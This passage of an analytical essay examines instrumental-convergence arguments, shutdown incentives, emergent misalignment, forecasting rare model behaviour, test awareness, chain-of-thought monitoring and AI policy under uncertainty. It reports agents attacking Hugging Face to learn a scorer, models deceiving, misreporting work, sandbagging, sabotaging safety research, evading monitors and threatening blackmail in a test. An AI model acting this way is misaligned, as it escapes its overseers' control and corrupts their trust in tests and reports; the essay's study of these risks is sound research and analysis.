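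Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose the agent is offered Dreamland instead of "off". Dreamland is a large set of harmless states that an agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If it has ten endings, there are 13 in all, and 77 per cent of the orders favour going there. Engineers could then make most agents safe just by offering them Dreamland. If that sounds absurd, it is presumably because a sensible agent would treat ten such similar endings as one. In that case, we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states on a diagram.

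Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue so much of it that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI might have such values too. To show that language models understand them, he asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

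That is good evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about how it will act during a long task, since people also give the right answer in an ethics class and behave worse at work.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more generous to Bostrom. *Instrumental Divergence* supposes that a superintelligence called Sia really does get her desires at random, and considers what she would do if she were perfectly rational. Gallow finds that she is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. He finds only three biases, towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards keeping choices open. Suppose she sees a different prize on each of ten days and may take only one. The first prize is her favourite one time in ten, so she will pass it up nine times in ten.

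But keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. Because playing may lead to further choices, most of her possible plans begin with playing. The case is contrived, since outside such games dying leaves an agent with fewer choices than surviving does, but it shows that the result depends on the situation as well as the goal.

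Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask somebody for a number between one and a billion, 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but neither is likely. However, Gallow is comparing complete plans, and even if no single plan is especially likely, many plans might begin with acquiring better technology. In the online discussion *Instrumental Convergence?*, he accepted that Sia would be somewhat biased towards such beginnings because there are more of them, but also somewhat biased against them because they leave more to chance. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

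Philosophers dispute even the bias towards keeping one's goals. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment when it fails to pursue a goal it has. But the chess robot plans ahead, so it can foresee that it will win fewer games if it stops caring about chess.

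### Does the argument assume a drive to dominate?

Pinker thinks that fears of AI confuse intelligence with the will to power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that the two go together in people because both came from natural selection, in which creatures compete. On his definition, intelligence can serve any goal, and dominating others is only one of them.

Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not imply a goal of dominating others, which is nearly the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that engineers need not give a machine that goal, but Bostrom concludes that the machine might have any goal at all. Omohundro's chess robot does not aim to dominate anyone and obstructs people only because they might switch it off. Pinker's criticism is therefore fair when applied to films about robot uprisings, but it does not address the instrumental argument.

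Pinker's better objection, in the same book, is that a machine clever enough to take over the world's factories would surely understand that the person who asked for paperclips didn't want that. Bostrom can accept this and still deny that the machine would therefore do what the person wanted. A tax lawyer may know what parliament intended and still show a client the loophole. The outcome depends on whether training makes a model act on what it understands. Language models usually do, which supports Pinker, but GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests.

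### From intelligence to power

A machine that wanted power would still have to get it. Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, separates the premise that some AI systems would seek power over people from the premise that the problem would then grow until humanity had lost control altogether.

Thinking harder doesn't always help. The clinical trials that Pinker mentioned would still take years. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires starting measurements that are 32 times more accurate, and no amount of thought can replace the instruments needed to make them. Extra intelligence is also worthless in some contests, such as noughts and crosses, where a careful child can always draw against a superintelligence.

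These examples are a good reason to doubt that a machine could master biology or economics overnight. They give less reason to doubt that it could gain power over people, because that rarely requires new science. Dictators have taken power using the knowledge of their day. A machine would only have to be better than its opponents at ordinary things such as persuasion, fraud and finding faults in software, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once.

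The cleverest people seldom run countries. Power usually comes from an office, an army or a network of allies, and a machine starts with none of these. But people are already giving AI systems access to their email, their code and sometimes their money, because this makes the systems more useful. A machine could gain a great deal of access just by doing its job well, without any plan to seize it. Access isn't the same as control, and banks already separate the two by letting clerks handle large sums while limiting each payment, keeping records and requiring a second signature. Giving machines access on similar terms would be much safer than giving it without such safeguards.

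### Could people switch it off?

A machine that depends on a large data centre seems easy to stop, because somebody only has to cut its electricity.

An off switch works only if people know that something is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press accounts, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's off switch was no use during the attack because nobody knew it was needed.

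The machine also has to be in one place. Training a leading model takes a great deal of electricity, but running a copy takes far less. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit that in a little over two hours, and about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. The chips would need perhaps 15 kilowatts, as much as five electric kettles. But such chips are expensive and mostly belong to companies that keep track of them, and a security team can watch for transfers of that size.

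People must also be willing to cut the power. If hospitals and banks came to depend on a system, switching it off might do more immediate harm than leaving it on, and officials would hesitate. But a machine that needs people to repair its power lines has an instrumental reason to keep them alive and cooperative. The reasoning that predicts resistance to shutdown therefore also predicts good behaviour while the machine needs people, so this behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

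A machine might even have an incentive to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that has the same goal as its user but isn't sure what that goal is. Let $U$ be a plan's value to the user. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is $E[U]$. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for a user who will stop it whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is $E[\max(U,0)]$, which is at least as high as either alternative.

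Suppose the plan is worth 10 with a probability of 60 per cent and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6 if the user always judges the plan correctly. If the user is wrong with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6-10e$, so the robot should wait as long as the user is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. In this example, the robot has a reason to defer only to someone who is less likely to be mistaken than it is. If it is 99 per cent sure that its plan is good, it should ignore any user who is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. The game shows that resistance to shutdown isn't inevitable, but it gives little reason to expect a machine to accept shutdown if it is overconfident or its goals differ from the user's.

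### What Rice's theorem says about prediction

Some people argue that predicting a strong AI is mathematically impossible, citing a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for *every* program, whether that program has it.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose we had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints "attack". To find out whether some program $P$ stops, we could write a new program that runs $P$ with its output hidden and then prints "attack". The new program prints "attack" exactly when $P$ stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

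In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used reasoning of this kind to argue that nobody could write a program that reliably contains a superintelligence. But Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works on all programs. Particular programs can be easy to predict. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "attack". Engineers can also design programs to make proofs about them easier. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a checker could be right every time it approved a program, and its users could refuse to run the rest.

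Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model that writes answers of limited length, because the model always stops. In principle, somebody could test every possible input, but if an input is 1,000 tokens long and each token is one of 50,000, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ inputs, which is far too many to test. This obstacle is practical, and a better method than trying every input might overcome it. Interpretability researchers are looking for one. An agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes is closer to the programs Rice had in mind, but so is a great deal of ordinary software.

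### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

Critics say the instrumental argument is too vague to test. If a machine seizes resources, its behaviour confirms the argument, and if it behaves well, a defender can say it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. A defender could also use Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" to excuse almost any failed prediction. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If raising the chance of success by a millionth is enough, almost any action might promote almost any goal.

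A narrower version of the argument is testable. It predicts that agents with quite different tasks will take the same unrequested steps, such as gaining access to more computers, when those steps would help with their tasks, and will stop when they wouldn't. An agent that resisted being shut down when staying on did nothing for its task would count against the argument, because it would seem to value survival for its own sake.

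The best-known case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. In its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

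This fits part of the theory well. Knowing how the scorer works would help an agent score highly on almost any task, so it is a clear instrumental goal, as is access to the computers that might hold that information. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a machine with a harmless goal would break into other machines. But these agents were taking a test of hacking, so the skill and the inclination to use it are less surprising than they would be in a chess robot. The agents also had much the same task, so the case can't show that agents with *different* goals converge. And METR's finding concerns the scorer, so it doesn't support the idea that the agents sought survival or lasting control.

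Riemer and Peter, who called the episode a gross failure of security governance, are right that better isolation would have prevented it. But weak security doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out, since ordinary software such as a spreadsheet would not have attacked anyone from the same computers. METR's reading does explain this. The two readings can both be true, and neither requires the agents to have developed a new ambition, since their desire for a high score could have come from training.

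METR's account of the motive is an interpretation. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, but the reasons a model writes down don't always match what caused its actions. The theory also leaves much of the episode unexplained. About 500 agents in the same test did not join the attack, and nobody could have predicted which ones from instrumental goals alone.

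## Whether a strong AI's conduct can be predicted from tests and smaller systems

Theory gives only a rough idea of how a strong AI would behave, so most researchers study existing systems. They extrapolate from smaller or earlier models, test new models before release, and look inside networks for the causes of their behaviour.

### From small models to large ones

Scaling laws predict a large model's average error but not its particular abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them from the small models' results.

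Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
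| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, a model will show almost no ability until it gets about 70 per cent of the digits right, and then its score will rise steeply. Counting correct digits instead would show steady improvement throughout. Schaeffer's team found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

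That explains many of the jumps, but a forecaster still has to know in advance which smooth quantity to follow. OpenAI had mixed success predicting GPT-4's performance in 2023. Using models with at most a thousandth of the computing power, it predicted fairly accurately how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but it couldn't do this for every task. One task described a gambler's bet and its result, then asked whether the bet had been wise given the odds. Earlier models had done worse the larger they were, because they judged the bet by its result, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

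### Emergent misalignment

Conduct is harder to forecast than ability because abilities usually improve as models grow, while conduct does not consistently get better or worse. Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour in others.

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an example of what they named emergent misalignment. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, gave malicious advice and deceived people in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

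Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes the control experiments in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the researchers replaced the flawed code with secure code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment seems to have depended on the answers harming unsuspecting users, since the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

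Evans knows of no theory that predicted this. His team also ran "a little survey" asking people who didn't know the outcome to predict it, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans thinks the result surprised most researchers, though the survey was too small to show what the whole field believed.

Evans discusses one possible explanation, that the training changes the character the model plays. Ordinary text contains many characters who are bad in general, and very few who sabotage Python code but are otherwise kind and honest, so a generally bad character may be easier to learn. He says this explanation is incomplete because networks can also learn narrow habits.

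Experiments on small models could easily have missed the effect. Evans's team found much less misalignment in weaker models trained on the insecure code, perhaps because those models didn't recognise its flaws. Later researchers produced the effect in weaker models with other training data, such as bad medical advice. The evidence on model size is still contradictory. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 models, mainly at the largest sizes. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and thirteen training datasets, reports no clear relationship with size. It also reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

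The rates vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27 to 35 per cent after training on medical, financial or sports data. *Position* (2026) reports about 5 per cent after training on examples that merely express odd tastes, so harmful training data may not be necessary. Some findings have also depended on trivial details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the experimenters corrected for length, further training could make the models misaligned again.

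These experiments used deliberately odd training data, but Evans describes two cases closer to ordinary practice. In the first, Anthropic trained a Claude model in roughly its usual way, on programming tasks that included some where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat, and when researchers then used it for real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. In the second, Anthropic trained models to answer every request, even harmful ones, so that it could measure dangerous abilities. It had been using these models internally before it found that they had unintended malicious tendencies.

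Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is predictable. Before giving a model the narrow training, they recorded its internal activity as it read the training examples. The activity for each example was a long list of numbers, and they averaged these lists. They then measured how far the model's activity was from that average as it read each of 822 ordinary requests that could be answered harmfully. Finally, they gave the model the narrow training, and another model rated how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

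The requests closest to the training examples received the worst answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between a request's distance from the training examples and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average, which also suggests that the effect depends on similarity to the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

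This is an advance, but it falls short of forecasting conduct. The correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 requests, which hide much of the variation between single answers. Li and colleagues also report the correlation for the network layer where it was strongest, which they could identify only after the training, although many other layers gave similar results. The distances, which nobody had a reason to measure before 2025, show which requests are likely to get the worst answers, but not how bad those answers will be.

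### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even when a model's training doesn't change, a small test can miss what the model will do in wide use. Suppose that it does something dangerous once in a million answers. The chance that 1,000 tests all come out clean is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\approx 99.9\%.$$

If a model does something dangerous in one of every million requests and answers a billion requests a day, it will do it about 1,000 times a day. Testers would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once.

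In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, describe a way to learn more from a small test. A language model calculates a probability for every word it might write, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to give it.

1. They collect some requests, such as 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
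2. For each request, they calculate the probability of the harmful answer. It is often tiny but rarely zero.
3. They take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to them. If $Q(n)$ is the highest probability to expect among $n$ requests, the curve is

$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ come from the fit.

4. They extend the curve to the number of requests expected in real use.

Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 requests has a 1-in-100-million chance of success, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1-in-a-million chance. The number of zeros has fallen from eight to six, or by a quarter, and on this curve it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests:

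| Number of requests | Chance that the most dangerous one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about ten chemical and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over all the sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 requests, 72 per cent were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

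The researchers also forecast misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different job descriptions, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used a small test to forecast the probability of a misaligned choice under the job description most likely to produce one, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no job description in the small test had made a misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a company would most need the forecast.

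A factor of ten is a large error by most engineering standards, but it is far smaller than the error of a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 tries and assumes there will be none. However, Jones and colleagues never forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in requests, and they assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as those in the test. That assumption may not hold, because attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, and a strong AI would get new kinds of work. The method also applies only to the model tested, so it can't forecast how the next one will behave.

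### Tests before release

To find out how their next model will behave, companies rely mostly on testing it after training. Internal tests led OpenAI in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them.

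Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop before a job was done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its permissions. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, got worse, although anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier models would probably have expected an improvement. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says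 that the model did worse on two unnamed safety evaluations. Outsiders can't tell how much worse, because the public accounts rely on what OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal.

A failed test can be enough to stop a release, but a passed test is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this problem with OpenAI in models they had trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But during training, the share of cases in which models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers found that this belief itself made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may reflect better recognition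 of tests. Models could also be aware of tests more often than these figures show, since a model can recognise a test without writing this down.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. Earlier Claude models had sometimes threatened to blackmail him, but this one never did. But as it read the emails, its internal activity contained patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns that signalled a test, the model sometimes made the threat. Switching off patterns might disturb a model in other ways, so Anthropic concludes only that awareness of the test may partly explain its good behaviour.

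A test can be much less informative if dangerous models recognise it. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that a safe model passes 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.5 per cent.

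Testers can make a test harder to recognize by using real work, as OpenAI did with its programming tasks. But they can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize a power grid, and a strong AI would presumably be better than today's models at recognizing a simulated one.

### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought sometimes reveals what their answers hide. Evans describes a model that wrote in its chain of thought that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, reasoned that people wouldn't like this, and then told the user that its goal was to be helpful.

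The ability to check a model by reading its reasoning may not last. Several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

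These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to hide, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor overall. But the two results are hard to separate. If the company's monitors rely partly on the written reasoning, they will flag a model less often when it reveals less there, even if it behaves no better.

The design of future models could make the problem worse. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times and so can do more computation before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

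### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research doesn't depend on what a model writes. As of late 2026, it can identify some of the concepts a model is using at a given moment and show, in particular cases, that they affect the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper behind Anthropic's blackmail experiment, is among the most detailed examples.

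A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer $\ell$ its activity is a long list of numbers, $h_\ell$, and it chooses its words from the final list, $h_{\text{final}}$. The researchers calculated how a small change at layer $\ell$ would alter the final list, both at that point in the text and later on. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell=E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

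Multiplying the model's current activity by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of what that activity tends to make the model output, now or later, though the model may output none of it this time. Anthropic calls this method the Jacobian lens because $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian.

For instance, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that the pattern helped to produce the answer. When they removed the strongest patterns of this kind, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but it could barely reason in several steps. The researchers compare these patterns to "global workspace" theory in neuroscience, in which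 many parts of the brain share a small amount of information.

The lens can also reveal hidden aims, at least when researchers have planted them. Anthropic examined a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. Even when the request was ordinary and the model's answer looked normal, the lens's list included "secretly" and "fraud". These cases are easier than a real investigation because the researchers already knew what was wrong.

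A training experiment is better evidence that such work can predict conduct. On the researchers' account of the inside of the network, a model reasons silently with things it might say, so training it to say different things when asked to reflect should change its conduct even when nobody asks. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it only on reflections about honesty and other principles. They then tested it, without interruption, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work. As predicted, its average dishonesty score, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. It rose again to 0.22 when they switched off the patterns for words such as "honest" and "ethical".

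The patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The lens reads only concepts that match a single token, so it might miss a plan that no single token names. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Well-practised behaviour can bypass these patterns, and a harmful habit might do the same if training had reinforced it enough. For these reasons, the researchers don't claim that watching the patterns is enough to detect a dangerous plan. They also don't know how the patterns change as models grow, so they can't predict what the lens will reveal in a strong AI.

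### Whether a theory is forming

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a more general science to develop. They admit that current understanding "remains primitive" and that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error. But they point out that researchers can record every step of training, so the difficulty is its complexity rather than any hidden information.

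Some researchers propose a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics. It would start from simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and from the limits that networks approach as they become very wide or deep. It would also use simple laws that hold across many systems, such as scaling laws. Some of this is already useful. Engineers can find good training settings on a small network and transfer them to a large one, avoiding expensive experiments at full size.

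So far this work mostly predicts averages. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without knowing where any molecule will go, and Simon and colleagues likewise want to describe "coarse aggregate statistics" of learning. They prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst one. Safety often depends on the worst case, since a model that is honest on average may still lie when a lie matters most. A general tendency to deceive could be one of the broad properties such a theory describes, but nobody has yet derived such a tendency from the rules of training. Simon and colleagues hope the theory will eventually support interpretability, and they compare their own field to physics and interpretability to biology.

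### From existing systems to strong AI

All these methods use evidence from existing systems to draw conclusions about one that hasn't been built. Engineers often do this without a full theory. Simon and colleagues note that working steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that people built aeroplanes partly by trial and error before aerodynamics could explain them.

Ship design shows what can make such a step reliable. In the early 1870s the engineer William Froude predicted the resistance of ships by towing small models through a tank. He had no complete theory of moving water, but he knew that a model and a ship make matching waves if their speeds are in proportion to the square roots of their lengths, so a model one-sixteenth as long must move at a quarter of the speed. Friction follows a different rule, so he measured it separately. He then had a warship, HMS *Greyhound*, towed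 at sea, and the results agreed well with his predictions.

Scaling laws similarly predict a large model's average error from the errors of smaller ones. Nobody has a comparable rule for conduct, because nobody knows what a small model and a large one must have in common to behave alike. For example, results on how emergent misalignment varies with model size are contradictory.

Without such a rule, a long run of successes can mislead. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which opened in Washington State in July 1940, had a much slimmer deck for its length than earlier suspension bridges. Its designers had calculated the steady push of the wind correctly. But the wind also made the light deck twist, an effect that had rarely mattered in heavier bridges, and the bridge collapsed after four months.

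Tests can mislead engineers too. Before the Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, its makers tested part of the cabin by pressurising it thousands of times. They had earlier put the same piece under much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal around the weak points, so it lasted far longer than the cabins of the aircraft in service. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954. The makers hadn't considered how the earlier pressure made the test piece different from the real aircraft. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

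Investigators recovered wreckage from the Comet airliners and found why they had crashed, and later airliners were safer. Trial and error works well when people can still correct the design after an accident and each new machine closely resembles the last. AI companies partly meet these conditions today, because they release new models every few months and can withdraw one that behaves badly. But GPT-6.1 Astra shows that conduct can get worse even between similar models. If a strong AI could hide its faults during testing and then prevent people from correcting them, its makers could not count on learning from the first serious failure.

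## What governments can do without a reliable forecast

A government that can't predict how strong AI would behave still has to decide what to permit and what to fund, and doing nothing is one of the choices. People draw opposite conclusions from this, most clearly in a 2023 exchange between Scott Alexander and the economist Tyler Cowen.

### Does not knowing make AI safe?

Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology. Printing helped bring about both the scientific revolution and the wars of religion, and nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw either. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction. He also thinks that people who argue about AI for long enough become too pessimistic, because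 it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how it holds together.

He argues separately that AI development should go ahead because the stability Americans have grown used to will end anyway, so governments may as well get the benefits of AI. He sees no prospect of an international agreement and fears that waiting would let China take the lead. He still supports research on making AI do what people intend, and has paid for some of it.

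Alexander replied on his blog, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in the title is to reason that nobody can predict what will happen, so everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and nobody would find that reassuring. He then tries three ways of rescuing Cowen's argument:

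1. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming, none has killed everyone, so the base rate is about zero. Alexander answers that a cleverer human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which gives a base rate of about 100 per cent. Someone has to argue for one comparison over the other.
2. There are 100 things that might happen, and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is 1 per cent. But anyone can shrink that figure by thinking up more scenarios.
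3. Nobody has proved the danger, so people should treat it as zero. Alexander says doctors reasoned this way about the new coronavirus. They said there was no evidence that it spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question, and it did spread.

The risk of an AI catastrophe can be substantial even if, as Cowen rightly says, any detailed story about AI is unlikely to come true, because many small risks can add up. If there were 200 independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 per cent.

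In his reply, Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the fault he finds in the second argument. If the question is whether AI will kill everyone, extinction gets 50 per cent. If the choices are extinction, a lesser disaster or neither, treating them equally gives extinction 33 per cent. He shows that ignorance isn't a reason to feel safe, but it isn't evidence of great danger either. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* draws the fairer conclusion that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

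Cowen's point that no option is safe is the better of his two arguments, because a policy has to be compared with the alternatives. Alexander hardly addresses it. The point counts against any plan to keep the world as it is, but not against cheap precautions, and Cowen himself supports at least one of those.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A government can sometimes choose well without knowing the probability, as long as it knows which side of a threshold the probability lies on. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss $L$, and that a rule costing $C$ would cut the expected loss by a share $r$. If the probability of catastrophe without the rule is $p$, the rule saves $prL$ on average. It is worth adopting when

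$$p>\frac{C}{rL}.$$

This table uses invented numbers to compare three rules for two people, one who puts the probability at 0.01 per cent and one who puts it at 10 per cent. In both cases, $L$ is 1,000 and $r$ is 0.1.

| Cost of the rule | Probability needed | Net result at 0.01% | Net result at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001% | gain of 0.009 | gain of 9.999 |
| 1 | 1% | loss of 0.99 | gain of 9 |
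| 20 | 20% | loss of 19.99 | loss of 10 |

These two people's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a thousand, yet both should accept the cheapest rule and reject the most expensive. They disagree only about the middle rule, so that is the only decision a better forecast would help with.

The weak point is $r$. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that the effects of a policy are as uncertain as the danger, and that nobody may know whether a policy helps or harms. If the cheapest rule cut the loss by only one part in 10,000, it would be worth adopting only if the probability of catastrophe were at least 1 per cent, and the two people would disagree about that rule too. A reporting requirement may cost very little and still not be worth having if nobody reads the reports. A rule that made catastrophe more likely could not be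 justified at any probability.

Decision theorists also have methods that use no probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With the rule that costs 20, the worst outcome is a loss of 920 (900 from the catastrophe and 20 for the rule), against 1,000 without it, so adopting the rule is the maximin choice. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off a choice leaves you than the best choice would have. Doing nothing could lead to a regret of 80 if the catastrophe happens, and adopting the rule could lead to a regret of 20 if it doesn't, so this method also favours adopting the rule.

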